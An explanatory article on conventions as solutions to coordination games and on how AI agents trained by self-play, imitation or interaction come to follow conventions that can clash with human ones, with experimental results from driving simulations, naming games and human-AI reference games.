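# Mixed populations of AI and human agents following different conventions

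## Conventions, coordination games and mixed populations

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Keeping left is a convention, meaning a regular way of acting that each person follows because the others do, when another way would have worked as well or nearly as well. Conventions also settle what words mean, what people accept as money, and who calls back when a phone call drops.

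AI agents, meaning software that acts with some independence, now take part in activities governed by conventions, such as driving. An agent can learn one convention in training and then meet people who follow another, and both sides may be harmed even though each behaves well among its own kind. Philosophers and economists developed the basic theory of this problem with only people in mind.

### What makes a rule a convention

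In *Of Political Society*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that people "cannot even pass each other on the road without rules". Some of the rules he found among waggoners and coachmen had an obvious purpose. A light carriage gave way to a heavy one, and an empty carriage to a loaded one. Other rules were nearly arbitrary, such as the one giving a carriage bound for the capital precedence over one coming from it, which Hume attributed to the great city's supposed dignity.

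In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume used the example of two men rowing a boat to explain why people keep to arbitrary rules. The men pull together without having promised each other anything, because each has an interest in rowing if the other rows, and each acts on the expectation that the other will. Such an arrangement grows slowly, as people repeatedly find that breaking it is inconvenient. In *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, Hume added that a scheme of this kind benefits everyone if all do their part but "loses all advantage, if only one perform". He compared it to a vault, in which each stone would fall if the others did not hold it up. Similarly, keeping left does a driver no good unless the oncoming driver keeps left too.

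Two centuries later the American philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), turned Hume's idea into a definition. Take a situation that keeps recurring in some population, such as meeting an oncoming car. A regularity in how people behave in that situation is a convention if

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform to it;
3. everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is one in which people need to coordinate and there is more than one way to do it.

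According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis's fuller version requires an alternative regularity that everyone would have preferred to follow if nearly everyone else had followed it, and that nobody can follow alongside the convention. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Drivers could also coordinate by talking, but this is slow. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, asked readers to imagine drivers who had to get out at every meeting and negotiate which side to take. On Lewis's account, precedent replaces this negotiation. A driver who has travelled around the United States has seen many cars keep right and almost none keep left. The driver infers that the person now approaching has had much the same experience, though with different cars, and will therefore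 keep right and expect others to do so. Each safe passing adds another precedent. The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the driver's sample. A driver whose precedents came from Britain, or from a simulator in which every car kept left, would reach the opposite conclusion by the same steps.

Lewis's definition requires particular mental states, and it is not clear that software has expectations in the required sense, let alone common knowledge. Some philosophers think the definition is too demanding even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak it by convention, because whether the language is arbitrary depends on their situation and not on what they think about it. Computer scientists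 usually use an even less demanding definition. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a convention as simply one of several possible equilibria of a coordination game (the narrow road example below makes these terms precise). By that definition, an AI agent can follow a convention whether or not it believes anything.

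### Law, moral norm and habit

Most countries have a law about which side of the road to drive on. Lewis granted that the highway patrol gives American drivers a second reason to keep right, besides the fact that other drivers do, but he thought it makes no important difference. Drivers would follow the convention even without a penalty. If everyone else drove on the left, any sane driver would do the same despite the patrol, because the danger of a crash outweighs the penalty.

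A moral norm typically requires people to act against their own interest. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, observed that when a norm conflicts with a person's immediate interest, the prospect of disapproval, ostracism or lost status sustains it. Pure coordination needs no such punishment, because people are already worse off when they fail to coordinate. The distinction is not sharp, and Young called both "social norms". Lewis expected conventions to become norms, since anyone who breaks one acts against the preferences of everyone present. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that the "ought" is part of what a convention is, not something that tends to develop later. The dispute matters little for two drivers on a narrow road, because each has enough reason to match the other without any "ought".

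Habit also differs from convention. People eat and sleep regularly, but not because others do. You can tell habit from convention by asking what someone would do if everyone else changed. A British driver who has just arrived in France is inclined by habit to drive on the left, but follows the convention of keeping right. Habit and convention normally work together. *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2003) used a computer model of many interacting drivers to study what habit contributes.

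The choice of which side of the road to drive on easily meets the definition of a convention. Drivers care very little which side it is, provided that the others use the same one. Either side can work, as in Sweden, where traffic kept to the left until 1967 and to the right afterwards.

Stopping at a red light is less simple. The meaning of the colour is conventional; the red light "could have meant 'go'", as the philosopher W. V. Quine remarked in the foreword to Lewis's book. When two drivers reach a busy crossing together, one stops and the other goes, but both follow the same convention, since a convention may prescribe different acts to people in different positions. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which both parties tie their actions to a shared signal and neither gains by ignoring it. But the third condition fails at an empty crossing, where a driver who goes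 through on red endangers nobody and one who waits does so because of law, habit or conscience.

Yielding to an ambulance similarly involves both a duty and a convention. Making room is a matter of law and morality, because the benefit goes to the patient and not to the driver who pulls over. Which way to pull over is a convention, because one car on the wrong side can block the gap the others have opened. This convention depends on the older one about which side to drive on, so American drivers yield to the right and Indian drivers to the left, in each case towards the near edge of the road.

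### The coordination game

A small table can represent the narrow road in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each driver chooses a side without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff, a measure of how good the result is for A, and the second is driver B's. Each driver gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

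| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game because each party does best by matching what the other does, and there is more than one way to match. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. If both drivers keep left and A alone moves to the right, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0. The same holds for B, so "both left" is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is "both right". The other two cells, where the drivers choose different sides, are not equilibria, because either driver could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by switching alone. If both switch at once, however, they fail to match again, as people do when they dodge the same way in a corridor.

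The game has one more equilibrium, in which each driver picks a side by tossing a coin and the two fail to coordinate in half of all meetings. Against a coin-tosser, left and right both yield an average payoff of ½, so neither driver has a reason to do anything else. Lewis excluded such states by requiring a convention to be a "proper" equilibrium, one that each party strictly prefers to any alternative, given what the others do.

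The two drivers have the same payoffs in every cell of the table, so there is no conflict of interest for goodwill to resolve. Even if both care deeply about avoiding a crash, they will still crash if one has learned "left" and the other "right". In the table, the two conventions are also equally good and every failure is equally bad. Where that is untrue, the payoffs influence which convention a population ends up with.

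### When two conventions are incompatible

Young pointed out that groups that seldom meet can settle on different conventions, even when they are otherwise alike, because of chance events early on. These differences do no harm while the groups stay apart, and some remain harmless when the groups mix. For example, a driver who says thank you by raising a hand can meet one who flashes the lights, and neither has any reason to change.

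Lerer and Peysakhovich gave an exact test for the harmful kind. Two conventions, each an equilibrium when everyone follows it, are incompatible if it is not an equilibrium for one party to follow the first while the rest follow the second. "Keep left" and "keep right" are incompatible because combining them lands in one of the cells worth 0, where either driver would gain by switching. Incompatible conventions can also do harm without causing a crash. Young noted that New South Wales and Victoria used different railway gauges until late in the twentieth century, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne required a mechanical switch on the way.

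A mismatch is a meeting in which the two parties follow incompatible conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, includes a small experiment that deliberately produced mismatches in the ambulance case. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the American rule of yielding to the right and another copy on the Indian rule of yielding to the left. A separate model described a traffic scene to both copies, and each chose what to do. The two copies failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without this training.

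Each copy had learned a rule that works in its own country, but this training made the pair far worse together. The size of the effect deserves some caution because GPT-3.5 is an old model and was choosing manoeuvres from written descriptions, not steering a car. The comparison was also with models without this training, not with two copies trained on the same country's rule, so part of the rise could come from the extra training itself. Still, a rise from 5% to 77.5% is what one would expect if the copies mostly followed the rules they had learned.

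### Mixed populations and the rate of mismatches

In a mixed population, people and AI agents meet and affect one another's results. They may all follow the same convention, since the AI agents may have learned the local one. But suppose a share q of the drivers on a road network keep right and the rest keep left. Suppose also that the population is large, drivers meet at random, and nobody switches sides during a meeting.

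Pick a meeting and look at its two drivers in turn. The first keeps right and the second keeps left with probability q(1−q). The first keeps left and the second keeps right with probability (1−q)q. These are the only two ways to get a mismatch, so the share of meetings that are mismatches is

2q(1−q).

At q = 0.1, the mismatch rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18% of meetings. It peaks at 50% when q = 0.5, the same rate as if everyone chose a side by tossing a coin. Most of the increase comes at low values of q. Raising the share of right-hand drivers from zero to 10% adds 18 percentage points of mismatches, while raising it from 40% to 50% adds only two.

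Individual drivers face unequal risks of a mismatch. A driver who keeps right meets one who keeps left with probability 1−q, while a driver who keeps left meets one who keeps right with probability q.

| Share following the minority convention (q) | Meetings that are mismatches | Risk per meeting, minority member | Risk per meeting, majority member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 10% |
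| 25% | 37.5% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every mismatch involves one driver from each group, so both groups have the same total number of mismatches, but the smaller group has more per driver. At q = 0.1, a minority driver faces nine times the risk of a majority driver.

Drivers in the majority are also at risk, because the risk accumulates over a journey. If only 1% of drivers are on the wrong side, a majority driver who passes 100 oncoming cars has a 63% chance of at least one mismatch (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A convention about greetings could easily survive that rate, unlike one about which side of the road to drive on.

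Real meetings are seldom random. Young's models assume that people meet mostly at random but with some bias towards their geographical or social neighbours. If followers of a convention mostly meet each other, mismatches are rarer than the formula implies. Automated vehicles confined to a few streets of their own, for example, would hardly ever meet a human driver. In addition, q should measure the share of meetings rather than the share of vehicles. A taxi that drives itself day and night takes part in many more meetings than a family car, so a small fleet can produce a large q.

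With the table's payoffs, a minority driver earns q per meeting on average and a majority driver earns 1−q. A driver who can choose therefore does better by following whichever convention more than half of the others follow. When the payoffs are unequal, the threshold is no longer one half. A human driver can switch right away, but an agent with a fixed convention will keep to it until someone retrains or reprograms it.

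## How AI agents come to follow a convention of their own

An AI agent can pick up a convention by practising against copies of itself, by learning from records of what people did in a particular place, or by dealing with other AI agents. Nobody has to choose the convention in any of these cases, and developers may not notice which one an agent follows until it meets someone who follows a different one.

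### Self-play

Many AI agents learn by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to take well-rewarded actions more often. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. If the task involves other agents, the simulator must include them. In self-play, they are copies of the agent in training, so its partners improve as it does, and the developers need no data about people.

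Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, which are zero-sum games, where one side wins what the other loses. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why the method is safe in such games. If self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent is a human who learned the game elsewhere. Coordination games offer no such guarantee, so "keep left" is an equilibrium policy on the narrow road but fails against a driver who keeps right.

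A 2019 traffic experiment showed AI agents developing a convention of their own. Ten agents moved around a grid, each seeing only its own goal and the agents nearby. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its goal, lost 5 for hitting another agent and lost 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers phased in the collision penalty over the first half of training because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving. They repeated the training 20 times, and the agents learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others, although the rewards favoured neither side.

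Lerer and Peysakhovich then put one agent from one run among nine agents from another. The lone agent's payoff was high if both runs had settled on the same side and lower if they had not. Longer training would not have fixed the mismatch, since each run had already found a solution that worked well within its own group.

Separately trained agents will often match by luck when there are only two possible conventions, but a lucky match is much less likely in tasks with more. In a second experiment, a "speaker" saw which of three coloured landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a "listener", which had to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give the three landmarks different symbols, and speakers and listeners from separate runs communicated badly.

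Self-play can also favor some conventions over others. In a third experiment, two agents could collect plants worth 1 point each or catch a stag worth 5 points to each agent, but only by reaching it together. No run of ordinary self-play produced joint hunting. Early in training, the partner rarely turns up, so going after the stag seldom earns points and the agents learn to collect plants. These agents then fail when paired with partners who hunt.

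The same problem appears in driving simulators built from real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely can drive backwards the whole way or keep to the wrong side of the road.

### Steering self-play towards an existing convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed a remedy that combines self-play with a little imitation. It works as follows.

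1. Record a few moves by members of the group that the agent will join. Each record pairs a situation s with the action a that somebody took in it.
2. Run self-play in the simulator as before.
3. At every update, also raise the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions in the recorded situations.
4. Put the trained agent into the group.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to minimising a single quantity, called a loss:

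L(π) = L_reward(π) − λ Σ log π(a | s).

Here π is the policy and L_reward falls as the agent earns more reward. The sum runs over the recorded pairs, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action. If that probability is 50%, the record adds 0.69 to the loss (with λ = 1, the value used in the experiments). At 90% it adds only 0.11. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but a loss to be minimised needs a minus.)

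In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for the newcomer to learn the group's side of the road. It earned almost as much as an agent trained with the group from the start. An agent that only imitated the same 20 moves drove badly, because 20 moves are far too few to learn how to reach a goal through traffic. The newcomer learned that through self-play and needed the observations only to identify which of two equilibria the group was in.

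A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. For a simplified learning process with two players, Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that starting from the observed moves never shrinks the basin of the observed convention, and that some observations enlarge it. The proof covers games in which a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely the partner follows it. Observations can also lead an agent to a convention that self-play alone would not reach. For example, after seeing moderate amounts of data from stag hunters, agents often learned to hunt stag.

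Constant pressure to imitate can make outcomes stable that otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns one point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally the only stable outcomes are all A and all B. If something forces one agent to always choose A, then four agents choosing B and one choosing A is also stable. In theory, reducing the imitation weight λ to zero during training removes this risk, although a constant λ caused no visible problems in the experiments.

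The remedy assumes that the group already has a stable convention that every member follows, so a town halfway through changing its rules would not qualify. The "existing group" in the experiments consisted of other trained agents, not people.

Another difficulty is that each observation must include the situation as well as the action. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, imagined a French driver in England who would have to record everything English drivers take into account, from the view in the mirror to their mental workload. Real visitors just notice that everyone stays on the left. The researchers therefore added a second program that tries to distinguish the agent's actions from the group's, and rewarded the agent when the program mistook its actions for the group's. This method needs only a list of actions, without the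 situations that led to them.

Such a list can rule out many policies. With four situations and two possible actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 policies, but only six remain if the group is known to take each action in half of the situations. Two or three full observations could then be enough to find the right convention in the three tasks that Tucker and colleagues tried, none of which was driving. However, an unrepresentative list will lead the agent towards a convention nobody follows.

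More recent work applies the idea to recorded traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues first fitted an imitation policy τ to as little as 30 minutes of human driving and froze it. They then trained a new policy π by self-play, for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, to minimise

L(π) = L_reward(π) + λ E[D(τ ‖ π)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's action probabilities depart from τ's, and E is the average over the situations that π encounters. The human data therefore influence π even in situations that nobody recorded. The reward was 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The researchers tested each policy by having it drive one car among replays of real traffic.

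| Training method | Human driving data | Collisions caused by the agent | Drives that left the road | Drives completed without either kind of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with imitation | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with imitation | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation, with some fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

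With half an hour of human driving data, the agent caused two thirds fewer collisions, but it left the road more often, so the share of clean drives hardly changed. The replayed cars could not react, so the test measured how well the agent fitted in with what people had done, not how people would have responded to it. Every car also started where a real car had been and headed for where that car had gone, which already revealed much about which side of the road to drive on. The agent probably learned subtler things from the human data, such as waiting for others to pass instead of driving through a narrow gap.

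*SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to human behaviour, but takes its reward for human-like behaviour from a large model of human driving. The older approach is to write the desired behaviour into the reward by hand. GIGAFLOW did this and, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, needed nine separately tuned reward terms.

Another line of research tries to stop self-play from forming arbitrary conventions. Its usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and have a limited supply of hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes two of the main methods. Other-Play removes conventions that rest on a choice between interchangeable options. Off-belief learning first trains an agent to read past actions only for their literal content, then lets it interpret more at later levels. These methods help strangers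 who have no convention yet, but they are less useful on a road, where left and right are interchangeable and a newcomer has to find out which one the locals chose.

The simplest way to get an agent to follow a convention may be to describe the convention to it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, a plain-language description of the conventions that human Hanabi players use. The agents wrote a playing policy as code and refined it by self-play. These policies coordinated better with a separately built Hanabi bot than earlier methods did. When the researchers used the policies to guide ordinary self-play, the resulting agents also did best of the methods tested when paired with bots trained on records of human games. This approach requires somebody to put the convention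 into words, which is easier for "a hint about a 5 means keep it" than for how large a gap is polite at a roundabout.

### Conventions inherited from training data

An agent trained through self-play can settle on an arbitrary convention, whereas one that learns from human records acquires the convention of the people who made them. This helps it coordinate with people who share that convention but causes mismatches with people who follow a different one.

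Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, measured the effect with real driving logs. They trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The policy had learned nothing wrong about Boston, but it reached its destination in only 42% of the Singapore test scenarios. The cities' road layouts also differ, so the side of the road cannot account for all the failures.

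The researchers then trained the policy further by self-play on a map of Singapore, with a penalty for departing too far from its Boston driving. Success rose to over 90%, and the driving came to resemble that of people in Singapore more closely, although the policy had not been trained on any of their driving. This was possible because the map showed the direction of traffic in each lane, and therefore which side of the road to use. A convention that maps don't show, such as who lets whom merge, would be harder to recover this way.

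The emergency-vehicle experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is a purer case, since the two agents differed only in the rules they had learned. The researchers had GPT-4 turn American and Indian driving rules into two sets of questions and answers, checked these by hand, and trained one model on each set. In each of 40 simulations, an ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road. In 31 of them, the two models' moves conflicted in a way that blocked its path.

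If each model had picked a side at random, they would have conflicted in only about half of the runs. The untrained models rarely failed (2 in 40 runs), probably because two copies of the same model have the same habits.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often such conflicts will arise in practice. Both parties were AI agents, so it did not test whether a human driver would have noticed the problem and adapted. Above all, the researchers created the conflict by teaching the models opposite rules and placing them on the same road without telling either model where the road was. A current model told it is in Delhi could probably state the Indian rule. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that better communication will make such failures rarer, except where agents must act within a split second or lack the resources to communicate.

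### Conventions that agents form among themselves

Agents can also arrive at a convention after training, by interacting with one another. Researchers usually study this with the naming game, in which members of a population try to agree on a name for something. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version. Each player starts with an empty list of words. At each step, a speaker and a hearer are picked at random. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has the word, both players delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list.

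No player in this game sees the whole population or aims at general agreement. Yet the number of words first grows, then the words spread from list to list, and finally one displaces the rest. Every successful meeting removes competing words, so a word that is slightly more common than the others tends to become even more common.

In the published version of the study, Flint and colleagues (2026) had language models play a variant with two words. In each meeting, two agents name a word at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and its instructions are to maximise its own points, with no mention of a population. Members of the same team had previously found that groups of such agents reach agreement without a leader. Flint and colleagues wanted to find out how the size of the group affects what they agree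 on.

Running thousands of language models through thousands of meetings would be very expensive, so the researchers built a table of each model's responses. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, they recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words. They could then simulate groups of any size by drawing from this table, and the results agreed closely with those of real model runs. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, and every group consisted of copies of a single model.

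An agent with an empty memory may already prefer one word, perhaps because of its training data, but a group of such agents does not always adopt that word. Groups of 24 showed three patterns. Some amplified the individual preference. Others settled mostly on one particular word although the individual agents had been neutral. In the rest, the agents agreed on the word they had individually disfavoured.

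The outcome also depended on the model. Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents tended to settle on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Yet single agents of all four models started with nearly the same leanings, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed that the groups would adopt incompatible conventions.

Group size also affected which word the agents chose. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups agreed on the same word in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. With another pair, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to choose the other. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

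The reason is that chance matters less in a large group. Among three agents, one or two lucky early matches can decide everything. Among a thousand, such accidents largely cancel out, and what remains is the average direction in which meetings push the agents' memories. Flint and colleagues described this push with an equation for an infinitely large group:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

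Here x_k is the share of agents in memory state k. The first term counts agents that leave this state when a meeting changes their memory. The second counts agents that enter it. A meeting between an agent in state i and one in state j occurs at a rate x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first of them ends up in state k. The two terms balance when all agents agree on either word. For most pairs of words, either only one of the two agreements is stable, or both are stable but the group starts in the basin of attraction of one. For one pair, neither agreement was stable in Llama groups, and large groups kept using both words indefinitely.

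These results come from deliberately simple experiments. The researchers chose words already known to provoke bias in language models, so more neutral options might produce weaker effects. Any agent could meet any other, and no group mixed different models or included people. Group size had the same effect when agents also gave short reasons for their choices, but the researchers tested this version less extensively.

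### Agreement among a thousand agents

Larger groups agree more predictably in the naming game, but a second study found that they may fail to agree at all, because each of its agents had to take in the whole group at once. In that study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia started with groups split evenly between two meaningless options. At each step they picked one agent, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

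The options had names such as "k" and "z", which the researchers kept swapping. When the options were called "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes" whatever the others had chosen. Real conventions will often have loaded names like these, and a preference inherited from training data may then decide which convention the group agrees on.

For nine of the ten models tested, one formula described the agents' behaviour well. Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then

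P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes leaned slightly against a small majority.

A majority can grow only when β is above 1. Suppose that 60% of the agents support the first option, so that m = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that option with a probability of almost exactly 60%, so the majority does not grow. With β = 3, the probability is 77%, and the majority grows with each round of choices. With β = 0.5, the probability is 55%, and the majority gradually disappears.

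Complete agreement requires a higher β. Even when all the others agree, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so in a group of N agents, about N·e^(−2β) will disagree with the rest at any time. This number falls below one only if β exceeds ½ ln N, the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derived more carefully. A group of 50 needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5.

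For most models β also fell as the list of agents grew longer, so each model had a group size beyond which agreement became practically unattainable. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, the researchers separated the two camps and gave each a new choice to agree on. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

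The limits for particular models are rough. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo, for example, rests partly on a single run with 1,000 agents. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and more capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, so current ones may well have higher limits. Agreeing on a letter is also not the same as teamwork. De Marzo told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

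Researchers disagree about why the limit exists. De Marzo and colleagues compared it to the limit on the size of informal human groups, and noted that the models did about equally well at simple counting whatever the length of the list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which re-analysed the problem, attributes the limit to perception, because agents find it hard to detect a narrow majority in a long list but easily detected a majority of 75 to 25 at every group size. The models' ability to count entries on request does not rule out this explanation, because an agent asked only for its opinion may not count them.

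If the perception account is right, the limit applies mainly to groups that start from an even split, and agents that join a large population with a clear majority would have no trouble following it. Whether that is desirable depends on what the majority does. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied agents from nine language models that were influenced by both the majority and their own leanings towards particular positions. Groups of individually well-behaved agents could get stuck for long periods in a position that went against those leanings, because each agent kept following the others.

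## What happened when people were paired with AI agents that had other conventions

In most experiments so far, people and AI agents with different conventions have coordinated poorly, even with plenty of practice. Two people who dodge the same way in a corridor usually sort it out within seconds, and a person and an AI agent could do the same if at least one adapted to the other.

A person and an AI agent may coordinate poorly for three reasons. They may start with no shared convention and no quick way to find one. One or both may fail to adapt to what the other does. Or they may perceive the situation differently, so that each misunderstands the other even when both are trying to adapt. These problems need different remedies. Developers can teach an agent a convention or train it to adapt, but it is harder to make it perceive situations as people do.

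### Describing ambiguous figures

Psychologists have long used a game with tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes, to study how conventions form. Two players see the same set of figures. One, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. At first the director needs a long description, but after a few rounds "the ice skater" may be enough. The short name is a convention because "the dancer" might have worked just as well.

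*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI agents and mixed pairs. The AI agent was GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can process images. Each pair played 50 rounds in five blocks, and each of the ten figures came up once per block. The players swapped roles after each round, and both saw which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had picked. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the 109 human participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person.

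| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | fell from 20 to 6 |
| Two AI agents | 56% | 99% | fell from 58 to 56 |
| Person and AI agent | 54% | about 70% | about 30 in the last block |

Guessing would give 10%. The AI pairs started about as badly as the mixed pairs but reached 86% by the second block. GPT-5 and people could therefore both learn from earlier rounds, but each learned much better when paired with its own kind.

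People mostly described the figures with analogies, such as the ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to list the shapes and their positions. Either style can work if both players use it. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model classify the descriptions. When two people played together, 68% of the descriptions were analogies and 12% were geometric. When two AI agents played together, 5% were pure analogies, 38% were geometric and 57% mixed the two.

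In almost every combination of roles, players reused more words from their descriptions after a success than after a failure. The exception was GPT-5 describing figures to a person, where success made no significant difference. People adjusted to GPT-5 by writing it longer messages than they wrote to other people, which may have kept short names from forming.

### Making the AI agent more humanlike

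In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. In trial games, it might begin with "leaping dancer" followed by a list of shapes, and end with just "leaping dancer".

Descriptions in the mixed pairs were now about as short as those between people, and 53% were analogies. Of the people who played with this version, 59% believed it was human, compared with 12% for the ordinary version and 84% for real people. But accuracy improved only slightly over the ordinary version and stayed far below that of human pairs. The mixed pairs also reused fewer words from one block to the next than human pairs did.

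This rules out GPT-5's long-windedness as the only reason mixed pairs fail, and makes it unlikely that the geometric style is the whole problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret images in similar ways before they can build a convention. A short analogy helps only if the partner sees the same likeness. All the figures in this game looked vaguely human, so several might have resembled a leaping dancer. But the researchers did not test this explanation directly, for example by asking people and GPT-5 separately which figure best fits a given name.

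Pairs of AI agents with the humanlike instructions were brief and accurate. This is less impressive because the researchers had refined the instructions in games between AI agents. The instructions might have worked better with people if the researchers had refined them in games with people.

### Why AI pairs failed in another experiment

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with pictures of baskets and found that even pairs of AI agents did not form conventions. In each of four rounds, the director described twelve baskets and the matcher had to put them in the same order. The players could chat freely and kept the same roles throughout. The AI agent was GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to "none".

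| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over the four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | rose from 80% to over 90% |
| AI agent | AI agent | 18 | fell from 92% to 77% |
| AI agent | Person | 17 | started at 85%, then fell by about 15 points a round |
| Person | AI agent | 22 | started lowest and did not improve |

Some of these errors had nothing to do with conventions, such as when GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. But it also adapted poorly. As director, it added new details to descriptions that had already worked. As matcher, it often repeated a whole description back where a person would have typed "got it". Some people asked it clarifying questions and gave up when that didn't help.

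*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between researchers from both studies, examines why the AI pairs in those studies had behaved so differently. It reports 40 sessions of the basket game between AI agents, using GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5. Half of the sessions used instructions like those of the basket study, which asked the models to be concise but informative. The other half used instructions like the humanlike ones, which demanded descriptions of one or two words in later rounds.

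GPT-5.5 pairs used 710 words a round with the gentler instructions and 76% fewer with the blunt ones. By the fifth round, the pairs given blunt instructions needed fewer than three words per basket and were 97.5% accurate. The researchers concluded that the instructions explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

That is convincing for length but not for accuracy. In the first tangram experiment, AI pairs reached 99% accuracy without being told to be brief. In the joint study, AI pairs were highly accurate with both sets of instructions, even when the model was GPT-5.2, whose accuracy had fallen in the original basket game.

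A likelier reason is that the model in the original basket game kept the text of earlier rounds but no longer received their images. It could reread an old description but could not see which basket it referred to. The tangram experiment and the joint study both kept the old images available. But the joint study did not test this change separately, and it also corrected other parts of the original program.

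The results for mixed pairs come from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, both about a year old. The joint study included no people, so we can't use it to judge whether newer models do better with them. Still, mixed pairs did worse than human pairs in both experiments, even though the experiments used different pictures, roles and rules for talking.

### Who adapts in a larger group

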